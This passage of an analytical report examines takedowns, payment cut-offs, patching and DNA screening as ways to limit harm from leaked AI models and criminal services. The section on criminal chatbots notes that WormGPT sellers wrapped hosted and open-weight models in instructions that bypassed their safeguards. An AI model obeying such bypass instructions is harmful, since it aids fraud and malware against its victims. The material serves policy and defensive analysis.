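The total that victims paid to all ransomware gangs is a better guide to how many criminals moved to other gangs than the case of one who persisted. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that this total was about a third lower in 2024 than in 2023. If every LockBit affiliate had taken the same business elsewhere, it should not have fallen. But another large gang, BlackCat, collapsed a few weeks after the LockBit takedown, and more victims were refusing to pay, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the disruption of LockBit.

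### Seizing attack-for-hire sites

The best measurements of a takedown come from a less sophisticated trade, the sale of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks, with subscriptions starting at a few dollars a month. Their customers tend to be young and unskilled, such as gamers who want to knock an opponent offline or pupils who want to disrupt an online exam.

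On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. On 5 May 2023 police seized 13 more, belonging to 11 booters, nine of which had already been seized once. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured what happened after the seizures. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor and rank the sites beforehand, which gave them a stake in the operation. They also had unusually good data, because the seized domains sent visitors to a warning page that the researchers ran.

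The researchers used four sources to measure the attacks themselves. Two, Hopscotch and AmpPot, are networks of decoys. Many booters amplify their traffic by bouncing it off badly configured machines, and the decoys pose as such machines and record whom the attackers target. The third source was alerts from customers of Netscout, a company that helps defend networks. The fourth was the booters' own advertised totals, which the researchers copied from 207 sites every Monday.

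Vu and colleagues compared weekly attacks with the number they would have expected from the underlying trend and the time of year. Their model expresses each effect as a coefficient, which converts to a percentage as follows:

change = e^coefficient − 1

The coefficient for Hopscotch was −0.499, so the estimated change was e^−0.499 − 1, or about −39%. The Netscout row covers only attacks using UDP, the type of traffic most associated with booters.

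| Source | Weekly attacks before and after the first wave | Estimated effect of the first wave | Estimated change around Christmas 2021, without seizures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | No clear change |
| Netscout | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | No clear change |

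Vu and colleagues summarise the result as a fall of 20–40% that lasted at most about six weeks. If the fall stayed constant for six weeks, it was equivalent to stopping all these attacks for 1.2 to 2.4 weeks (0.2 × 6 and 0.4 × 6). If it shrank steadily to zero over that time, it was equivalent to 0.6 to 1.2 weeks. The equivalent figure for closing the piracy site kino.to was about 1.3 weeks.

Even these figures may overstate the effect of the seizures. Attacks often decline around Christmas, and in two of the four sources they had fallen by about as much the year before, when police seized nothing. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures contributed, because all four sources showed a significant fall in 2022 and only two did in 2021. They describe the estimate as an upper bound on the combined effect of everything that happened that month. The ranges are also wide, and the one for Hopscotch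 runs from a 3% fall to a 62% fall.

The second wave had no statistically significant effect in any of the sources. By then the operators had practice. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours, usually under a nearly identical name. After the second, all 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours. The typical time between registering a new domain and getting the site working fell from eight hours to two.

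The revived sites returned quickly but attracted 80–90% less traffic than the originals had, and 23 booters never reopened after the first wave. Two of those 23 operators openly gave up and tried to sell their source code or looked for freelance work, while the rest left quietly. The traffic figures alone would exaggerate the damage to the market, because attacks recovered. They did so partly because two major booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and partly because many small ones started up.

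Although the researchers' numbers may look discouraging, *Taking Down Booters*, a post on their group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, argues that even short disruptions are worthwhile when attacks would otherwise peak, such as during school holidays. It adds that repeated waves could leave booters to a smaller group of committed criminals. Police have continued the takedowns, but the market appears resilient. In April 2026, more than three years after the first wave, forces from 21 countries took down another 53 domains and arrested four people, The Hacker News reports.

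### Warning the customers

Few booter customers take precautions against being traced. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a VPN or similar service, and none came through Tor, a network that hides users' locations. Many customers also believe that buying an attack is legal. Both facts make them good candidates for a warning, and police generally prefer warning customers to prosecuting them because they think most are minors.

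Between December 2017 and June 2018, the NCA bought Google advertisements that appeared when people in the UK searched for booters and told them that DDoS attacks are illegal. An earlier evaluation, which Vu and colleagues summarise, found that attacks on UK targets stopped growing during those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising. The effect vanished shortly after the advertisements stopped. Similar campaigns elsewhere in Europe had mixed results.

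If attacks on the UK would otherwise have grown steadily by 20% over the six months, holding them level, at a cost of a few thousand pounds, would have averted as many attacks as stopping them completely for about 2.3 weeks. That would roughly match the better estimates for the December 2022 seizures. The 20% is only an illustration, but it shows how a weak measure can avert as many attacks as a dramatic one if it lasts.

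For the 2022 operation, the NCA also set up fake booters. People who registered saw a warning, and officers later visited a few of them. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded within about a week of its peak. The larger aim was to make customers wonder whether the next site they tried belonged to the police. Vu and colleagues found some evidence that this worked. On a popular hacking forum, people who had mocked the abilities of British police five years earlier now discussed the risk of arrest, and far fewer claimed that booters are legal. But attacks had recovered by then, so the change in opinion on one forum evidently did not produce a lasting change in behaviour across the market.

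The April 2026 operation gives police a far larger group to warn. They obtained databases covering more than three million accounts and began sending emails and letters to the users they had identified. If they sent the warnings in randomly chosen batches, researchers could compare how many users stopped after a warning with how many stopped while still waiting for one.

### Criminal chatbot services

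Criminals already sell access to chatbots that will help with fraud and malware. WormGPT, the best-known brand, appeared in 2023, and its developer closed it within months after press attention. Other sellers soon reused the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later versions and found that one ran on xAI's hosted model Grok and the other on Mistral's open-weight model Mixtral. The sellers had added instructions that bypassed the models' safeguards. Later that year researchers at Palo Alto Networks described WormGPT 4, which cost $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access, and KawaiiGPT, which was free on GitHub.

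These services therefore often add little to somebody else's model. If the model is hosted, its developer can close the seller's account without involving the police, although a seller using stolen accounts can switch to another. A seller with an open-weight or leaked model does not depend on the developer, so the remaining targets are the same as for a booter: the website or chat channel, the server, the payments and the customers.

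Investigators should be able to find such a service because it has to advertise. Before the booter seizures, police made test purchases to confirm what each site sold. They could likewise buy access to a chatbot and then apply the tests that identify a model's ancestry from its answers alone. This would help separate services that run a leaked model from the many that would probably only claim to.

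Seizing the server would delay the seller only briefly. A data centre with a 10-gigabit connection can download a four-bit copy of a model the size of GLM-5.3 in roughly five minutes. Experience with booters suggests that a determined operator might be back the next day.

Losing customers could hurt a chatbot seller more than it hurt the booters, because large models are expensive to run. Renting an eight-chip server at $16 an hour costs about $11,700 a month, so at WormGPT 4's price an operator would need 234 subscribers to cover the rent. If a seller with 1,000 subscribers lost 80–90% of them after a seizure, as the revived booters lost their traffic, the remaining 100 to 200 would not cover it. The seller could raise prices, use a smaller model or run everything on a stolen cloud account, but each option makes the service worse or riskier to operate.

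Some booters also sold their attack capacity to smaller sites, and ten suppliers accounted for 97% of the automated requests that Vu and colleagues recorded. If chatbot sellers also come to share a few large suppliers, police could disable many storefronts by seizing one supplier's servers. A fake service run by police could work too, since buyers can't easily check who is running the model or reading their requests.

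### Models that nobody outside can see

All of these methods depend on activity that outsiders can see. A person who runs a leaked model privately has no customers and no need to advertise. A Cobalt Strike server must stay in contact with infected computers, but a model that writes malware or plans a fraud can run on a machine with no internet connection. When someone uses a leaked model as an agent to attack other systems, the target's owner sees the attack but usually cannot tell which model directed it or where that model is running.

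Police can still act against the servers the attacker uses afterwards. Like malware written by hand, malware written with a leaked model often needs a command server, and a hosting provider can disconnect that server without knowing whether the attacker used a model. The campaign against Cobalt Strike would therefore have hindered some AI-assisted attackers too.

However, it worked by recognising one product that thousands of criminals were using. A capable model could write each attacker a different tool, so no two command servers would need to look alike. Recorded Future expects criminals to use AI increasingly to avoid detection and recover from disruption, though in 2025 it had not yet seen this widely in the servers it tracks. If this becomes common, defenders will have to recognise malicious servers by what they do, which usually takes longer than matching them to a known product and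 gives attackers more time before a takedown.

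## Cutting off payment to sellers

Many booter operators were back online within two days after police seized their websites. A seller who loses the ability to take card payments usually takes longer to recover, because a bank has to agree to open a new account. Far fewer companies handle card payments than host websites, so refusals by a few of them could affect many sellers at once.

### How a card payment reaches a seller

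When someone pays an online shop by Visa or Mastercard, the shop sends the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank, which uses the card network to ask the customer's bank to approve the payment. If the customer's bank approves, it usually transfers the money about a day later. Many shops use a payment processor, which handles the technical side and sometimes also arranges the bank account.

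The acquiring bank takes a risk on every shop it accepts. Customers can dispute a charge months after a purchase, and if the shop has disappeared by then, the bank bears the cost. The card network can also fine the bank for serving a seller who breaks the network's rules, and can ultimately stop it from opening accounts for shops.

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains how banks and processors protect themselves. They might charge a high-risk seller fees of 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for an ordinary shop. They also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months. A seller taking $1 million a month could therefore have $600,000 held back, and could lose all of it after a complaint of criminal activity.

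### Three banks behind most of the spam

*Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) used nearly a billion links, collected from spam emails between August and October 2010, to study shops selling medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software. These shops used about 69,000 web domains but belonged to only 45 sales programmes. A programme typically ran the shops and took the payments, while independent spammers advertised the shops for a commission.

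To find out which banks the programmes used, the researchers tried to buy 120 products with prepaid Visa cards. Banks authorised 76 of the purchases, and the researchers identified only 13 acquiring banks from the payment records. Three banks served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam for these goods. That figure measures advertising, so their share of sales could have been different.

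Other parts of the trade were concentrated too. One Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains, but a seller could replace a domain for less than a dollar. Arranging a new account directly with a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no intermediary that would provide one in under five days. Over another four months of purchases, several programmes changed banks, but only one bank appeared that was not already on the list.

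Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to pay the listed banks for certain types of online purchase. A few test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. American card issuers had already blocked some online gambling payments in a similar way.

### What happened when brand owners complained

Brand owners soon took a narrower approach, buying goods from the shops and reporting the shops to the card networks, which identified the acquiring banks and told them to act. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 programmes for about two years. They completed 429 of 676 attempted purchases and obtained details of roughly 170 complaints. In nearly every case, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

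The researchers then checked where each programme's next payment went. For comparison, they did the same for accounts that had disappeared without a complaint.

| Accounts that disappeared | Number | Next payment through the same bank | Through a different bank | No further successful purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, after a complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
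| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints against medicine sellers mostly made them change banks. They were no more likely to stop taking payments than sellers whose accounts had closed for other reasons. Software sellers were about twice as likely to stop, but only six accounts (38%) did.

The sellers themselves provided better evidence that the software trade collapsed. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its advertisers that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. A large software company had complained about every programme and pursued each new account, whereas complaints about medicines were less consistent. An unrelated banking crisis may also have contributed, because it affected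 one of the four banks that software sellers relied on at about the same time. The study ended some eight months later, so it cannot show whether the trade eventually recovered.

Even a seller who found another bank could lose a lot of money. McCoy and colleagues report that the old bank often held back more than $1 million. The test purchase used to support a complaint cost only a few tens of dollars.

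### How the sellers adapted

Two software programmes kept their banks by dropping the products of the company that was complaining. They still sold counterfeit copies of other companies' software, because only a brand's owner could complain about its products. Some medicine sellers replaced brand-name drugs with generic equivalents for the same reason.

Others disguised their payments. Card networks require a code for each type of business, and in 2010 nearly 90% of the medicine purchases carried the right one. After Visa tightened its rules, sellers increasingly posed as grocery or cosmetics shops, and by mid-2012 close to 70% of the codes were wrong. One software programme ran its sales through the account of a Spanish car-rental agency. Banks close such accounts quickly once they notice them, even without a brand complaint.

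Sellers also tried to keep investigators from buying anything. Fourteen medicine programmes phoned customers to check their orders, and some asked for a scan of an identity document. These checks also put off real customers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through after a programme began asking new customers for photo identification.

### Cryptocurrency and sanctions

Some sellers who lost card payments in 2011 and 2012 turned to bank transfers, Western Union, cash on delivery or Bitcoin. McCoy and colleagues heard that the software sellers who tried PayPal and Bitcoin had little success. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that payment pressure also limited booters' ability to take money and made it riskier. But the trade continued, and in December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of 48 booters.

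Cryptocurrency is a better substitute for card payments when the buyer has little choice. Ransomware gangs demand it from their victims, so card networks have almost no influence over them. But governments can put pressure on the exchanges where criminals convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The US Treasury sanctioned Garantex, a Russian exchange used by ransomware gangs, in April 2022, but the exchange stayed in business for almost three more years. In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers and froze more than $26 million. That August the Treasury sanctioned Grinex, an exchange it said Garantex employees had created to continue the business. Sanctions on an exchange seem to achieve little while its home country tolerates it, and even a seizure may only move its customers elsewhere.

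### Civitai loses its card payments

Civitai, the image-model site that banned models of real people in May 2025, earns money from memberships and Buzz, a currency users spend to generate images. Civitai (2025) later said payment processors had told it in January to remove all sexual content or lose their services.

Civitai offered less than that. According to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, it banned depictions of incest, self-harm and certain fetishes. It also stopped users from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find.

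These concessions did not keep Civitai's payment processor from leaving. Civitai announced in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that the processor would leave on 23 May, but it left a day early. On 22 May, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, sexual or not. It said in *Policy Update* (2025) that it had to impose the ban to continue talks with other payment companies. It also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that week.

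404 Media covered both events in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* and *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, but relied on Civitai's announcements for the reasons. Those announcements do not name the processor, so we have only Civitai's word for what the processor demanded.

In May, Civitai expected to accept cards again within a month, but it did not do so until October, and then only on Civitai Green, a separate site without sexual content. On the main site, the number of Buzz buyers had fallen 53%, from 29,500 in April to 13,800 in September, although customers could still pay with gift cards or cryptocurrency. Some of those who stopped buying may have stocked up, because Civitai had urged users to buy annual memberships and large packs of Buzz before the cut-off. The figures also include people making lawful images, so they do not measure the effect on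 abuse.

Civitai seems to have separated the two businesses further since then. Sogni (2026), a competitor with a reason to publicise Civitai's troubles, reports that Civitai moved sexual content to a separate site in April 2026 and that customers there can pay only in cryptocurrency.

### Where the banned models went

*Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) surveyed 221,304 items on Civitai before the ban and found that 15% were models of real people. Wagner and Cetinic later gave 404 Media a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted. In July 2025, the reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, or about one in ten, which is less than the earlier estimate of one in seven. Volunteers were still uploading more at the time.

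The rescued models were also harder to find. Uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so they did not appear when users searched Hugging Face for a celebrity's name. Users had to know about a separate website that matched each deleted model to its new address. That site also accepted file hashes, which suggests that many of the copies were unaltered. If so, Hugging Face could have found them by checking its files against the same hashes.

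Many users moved to Tensor.Art, another commercial site, but the payment companies had influence there too. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that Tensor.Art restricted sexual models and models of celebrities in July. Pressure from payment companies can reach several commercial rivals within weeks, whereas police raids on one piracy site tend to leave its rivals free to take its users.

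The same pressure does not work on people who ask for no money. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 fake sexual images and videos from 41 days of posts on a 4chan board in early 2026. Volunteers made them at other users' request, and the most prolific volunteer made 780. About 56% of the images and videos showed people who were not public figures. Two-thirds of the videos came from Wan, an open-weight model that can animate a single photograph, so making them did not require a model trained on the victim. No comparable count exists from before Civitai's ban, so the ban may have reduced the total, but it clearly left a large free supply.

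### Who decides what people may sell

Civitai argues that payment companies have become gatekeepers over lawful work, and complains that they treat AI sites as high-risk for allowing adult content "even when it's legal and moderated". The ban on depicting real people also covered innocent pictures, including fan art of Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. To ban such pictures, a government would have to pass a law and defend it in court, whereas a payment company can simply end its contract with a site. A site that loses access to both Visa and Mastercard has no comparable alternative.

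One reply is that payment companies risk their own money and should be free to turn down customers. Losing card payments did not stop Civitai from publishing. Voluntary rules had also left gaps. *Deepfakes on Demand*, published the same month as the ban, found it unclear whether Civitai's terms prohibited depicting people without their consent.

This reply is more convincing for complaints about particular sellers than for general pressure on a whole site. A brand owner had to buy a product and show that it was counterfeit, so a shop selling genuine goods had a defence. Levchenko and colleagues noted a legal basis for blocking payments for counterfeit goods, pirated software and regulated medicines, but said that herbal products were more difficult. Civitai said its payment processors wanted all sexual content removed, including content that harmed nobody.

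The narrower process would suit leaked weights. A developer or the police could make test purchases and report any chatbot running the developer's leaked model to the card network. The developer would have to pursue every seller, as the software company did, or customers would move to the ones it had missed. Sellers could respond by switching to an open-weight model, as the software programmes did when they dropped the complaining company's products. If payment companies instead refused every site that carried modified models, security researchers would also lose lawful tools.

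Losing card payments could put a small chatbot service out of business. A service with 400 subscribers would keep only about 187 if it lost the same share of them as Civitai did of its buyers. At WormGPT 4's price, it would need 234 to cover its server rent. But a seller who already accepts only cryptocurrency would lose no subscribers.

Payment companies can sometimes get free files removed too. The models that Civitai deleted were free to download, but the site needed card payments for its other services. A torrent brings in no such payments, and the people who spread the LLaMA weights did not charge for them. Someone who downloads a free copy and rents a server to run it does make a payment, but on the card network it looks like any other purchase from a cloud company.

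## Repairing the targets after attack tools leak

When someone runs a leaked model privately, hosts, police and payment companies may have nothing to act against. But that person can only break into a computer system that has a weakness. The system's owner can repair the weakness, which reduces what people can do with the leaked file even though it doesn't remove the file.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do things a system should prevent. An exploit is a program or method that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and a patch is an update that removes the vulnerability. An exploit stops working on a machine that has the right patch, however many people have copies.

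### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The stolen tools included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network. According to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch, described in its *MS17-010* (2017), on 14 March 2017. Brumaghin, writing for the network company Cisco, notes that Microsoft also explained how to protect machines that could not install the patch. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month after the patch was released.

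WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examined the damage to England's National Health Service (NHS). Every NHS organisation that WannaCry infected was running either unpatched Windows or a version that Microsoft no longer supported. The NHS's computing agency had sent warnings in March and April.

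The patch protected the machines that had it, but their owners could still face disruption when others failed to install it. Of the 80 NHS trusts that reported disruption, 46 had no infection. Some had shut down their email or other systems as a precaution.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) compared hospital records from the week of the attack with a baseline. Infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and the lost activity was worth £5.9 million. Total activity across all trusts did not change significantly, so other hospitals may have treated some of these patients. The paper found no difference in deaths. England's health department put the total cost at £92 million, mostly for computer work after the attack.

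Nobody knows how many infections the patch prevented. WannaCry infected a small share of the hundreds of millions of computers that ran Windows, but a security researcher also activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped it from locking more machines. People also used the exploit more than the visible attacks suggest. According to the security firm Proofpoint, cited in International Business Times, criminals had been using it since April to make infected computers generate cryptocurrency, possibly on a larger scale than WannaCry.

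NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the patch. *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) examines it as a Russian cyberattack. It resembled ransomware but destroyed data permanently, and it spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) found that disruption spread from the companies NotPetya hit to their customers, amplifying the initial fall in profits fourfold, and that customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more.

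The patch gave less protection against NotPetya than against WannaCry. NotPetya used EternalBlue on vulnerable machines, but it also stole passwords that let it reach patched machines on the same network. A company that had updated 99% of its 1,000 computers still had ten through which the attack could spread. The first infections came through a corrupted update to Ukrainian accounting software, so customers who installed it promptly let the attack in.

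Even steady patching would have left many machines exposed. If owners had patched half the remaining vulnerable computers every 30 days, about 26% would still have lacked the patch when WannaCry struck, and 9% when NotPetya did. Some owners could not update in time because Microsoft made a patch for the obsolete Windows XP available to everyone only after WannaCry had begun to spread.

### The copies of Mirai

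The Mirai malware took over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers and used them for DDoS attacks. One of its creators posted the source code on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017), a study covering seven months, identified 33 groups of command servers that shared no infrastructure. One person may have run several groups, but the number suggests that many people were operating their own versions.

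Mirai infections peaked at about 600,000 devices in late November, two months after the release, by which time one new version had gained another way to infect routers. The creators pleaded guilty in an American court in December 2017, but their arrests could not remove the released code from circulation. In 2025 Aisuru, a botnet that researchers traced to Mirai's code, launched some of the largest DDoS attacks ever recorded.

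Mirai lasted partly because its targets, such as cheap cameras, were hard to repair. Microsoft can patch most Windows computers automatically, but the cameras come from many manufacturers, some of which issue no updates, and their owners may not notice that anything is wrong. A leaked model could find flaws in such devices as easily as in maintained software, but often nobody would fix those flaws.

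### What a head start would buy after a model leaks

The NSA could tell Microsoft which flaw EternalBlue exploited. If a model skilled at finding vulnerabilities were stolen, its developer could not give software vendors a complete list of flaws to fix, because the model could find flaws that nobody yet knew about. But the developer would still have a copy of the weights, and probably more computing power than the thief. It could use the same model to search important software and report flaws before the thief found them.

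Anthropic tried something similar with an unreleased model. In April 2026 it gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before other companies developed models with similar skills. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more in June. The restriction was imperfect, since the Discord group also gained access.

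Finding flaws was much easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws the model had rated serious and confirmed that 90.6% were real. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

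Anthropic publishes a running count of flaws of all severities. The May figures below come from a post by the security project Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's current dashboard (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects with reported flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
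| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 23 weeks, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. Even if Anthropic stopped reporting flaws, clearing the backlog at that rate would take almost four years.

The true backlog could be smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be mistaken, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But even if all 629 patches were for the 1,862 flaws that outside firms had checked, about two-thirds of those flaws would still be unpatched. The count also leaves out confirmed flaws that Anthropic has not yet had the capacity to report.

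Outsiders have questioned the data. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number of patches odd and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. The security company VulnCheck examined the published records after five months and found many discrepancies, although it considers AI tools extremely useful for finding vulnerabilities. These criticisms are a good reason to distrust the exact totals, but they do little to challenge the finding that repairs are slower than discovery, an unflattering result for Anthropic's project.

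Organisations that employ their own programmers can move much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Claude model found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, later found and fixed 271 in one version while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic also reports that business customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. That is about 30 times the weekly rate for the open-source reports, though these flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix.

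A patch then has to reach users. The benefit of a head start can be written roughly as:

share of flaws closed = share found × share patched × share of machines updated

Suppose defenders find 60% of the flaws that attackers would find with the same model, programmers patch half of those, and 70% of machines get the patches in time. The head start would then close 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 21% of the openings. If attacks fell by 21% for a year, that would equal about 11 weeks without attacks. By the best estimate, the booter seizures of December 2022 had an effect equal to at most 2.4 such weeks.

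Repairs have this advantage because a patched flaw normally stays patched, whereas the operators of a seized server can bring it back under another name. But attackers can use the flaws that remain, so harm may fall by much less than 21%. Someone determined to enter one particular network may need only one flaw.

A public leak might leave no time for these repairs. The LLaMA weights spread within hours, while Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Most of the defenders' head start therefore has to come from access to the model before it leaks. If the developer detects a private theft early, defenders might have more time, as they did after the NSA's warning.

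A leak would also upset the usual timetable for publishing flaws. Researchers normally disclose a vulnerability 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give users time to update. Waiting is safe only if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw themselves. Once attackers have a model that can find it, waiting leaves system owners unaware of a danger they could reduce, for example by disconnecting a vulnerable system.

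Publishing a fix starts another race, between users installing it and attackers working backwards from it to the flaw. GLM-5.3 worked backwards in this way in a Firefox test, which *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes in full. Installing fixes sooner after they are published would help against both leaked and open-weight models.

### When patching itself causes damage

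Installing every patch immediately is risky too. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. Yuval Itzchakov, who runs technology at a security company, said organisations were installing emergency patches on core systems within hours, often without full testing. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some patches for flaws found by AI had caused systems to fail.

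Hurried patching probably contributed to that month's outages in banking, travel and office software, but their exact causes remain unclear. American intelligence officials had found no sign that the outages were connected. If a leak forced thousands of organisations to update at once, the updates themselves could cause some of the disruption.

Prioritizing repairs would reduce that risk. Of the 100,000 vulnerabilities publicly disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or about 1.4%. Repairing those first makes sense while attackers lack the time or skill to use the rest. But a leaked model could make many of the others worth exploiting, and past attacks would then be a poorer guide to which repairs are urgent.

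Specialists are also in short supply. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical disclosures in October that strained the teams that respond to break-ins. Lambert sees this as a sign that the system is working, since more people are now repairing the internet. But responding to a leak during such a rush would require the same people. Some defences can reduce this pressure because they don't depend on a particular patch. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs that help defenders notice intruders.

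### Screening DNA orders

Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that people can install in minutes. A model might help someone plan to make a dangerous virus, but making it also requires physical materials, often including synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check requested sequences against known dangers and verify the customer. Like controls on drug precursors, such screening restricts a physical step without trying to recall the information.

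The United States issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that organisations receiving federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, and report suspicious ones. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

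It also covers benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the laboratory. These machines may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, except for limited offline use under tested conditions. This resembles New York's plan for 3D printers, but the screening software compares genetic sequences instead of the shapes of gun parts.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. A Senate bill (S. 3741) and a House bill (H.R. 10197) could extend screening to the rest of the market, but neither has become law. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (FAI, 2026) presents an open letter asking for such a law. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes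 parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep selling to American customers.

Gaps in coverage matter because a refused buyer can try another supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. Meeting that target could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers without full screening, so they also want to keep buyers from learning which suppliers those are. Mandatory reporting would help by making every failed attempt risky. Attempts are probably too rare for researchers to measure the effect of screening the way they measured the effect of precursor controls.

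### Harms that owners cannot repair in advance

Defenses against fraud aimed at people can be only partly repaired. A bank can delay an unusual payment, and Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview helped one bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But no update stops people from believing a convincing message from someone posing as a relative. Training and warnings may help, but people forget them, and fraudsters can switch to a different story.

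Fake sexual images leave the victim even less to repair. One photograph can be enough to make them, and most people cannot remove every picture of themselves from the internet. Taking down copies may limit how many people see an image, but it cannot undo the humiliation. Removal has the same limits for private information that a model helps someone find and publish. A warning period gives likely victims of these harms almost nothing to fix, so protection depends mainly on the sites, sellers and users who spread the material.

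## Whether partial suppression is enough when a few users could do great harm

Studies of crackdowns on piracy, drugs and malware measure average effects, such as how far site visits, hospital admissions or attacks fell. Averages are useful for judging harms that are common but individually limited, such as fraud, and less useful for judging the worst harms feared from leaked weights. If the concern is that a leaked model will help one person release a dangerous virus, what matters is how likely it is that nobody succeeds.

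### The chance of at least one success

Suppose *N* people try to cause a catastrophe with a leaked model, and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever the others do. Each person fails with probability 1 − p, so they all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The table sets p at one in a thousand. Nobody knows the true value of p or N, so these figures are only illustrations.

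| People who try | Chance of at least one success | Chance if enforcement stops 80% of them | Share enforcement must stop to get the chance down to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 18% | 95% |
| 10,000 | Nearly 100% | 86% | 99.5% |

In every row, enforcement cuts the expected number of successes by 80%. In the last row it falls from ten to two, which is a large benefit if each success does separate, limited damage, but a small one if a single success would be catastrophic. When the danger is already low, as in the first row, enforcement reduces it by nearly the same proportion as the expected number of successes.

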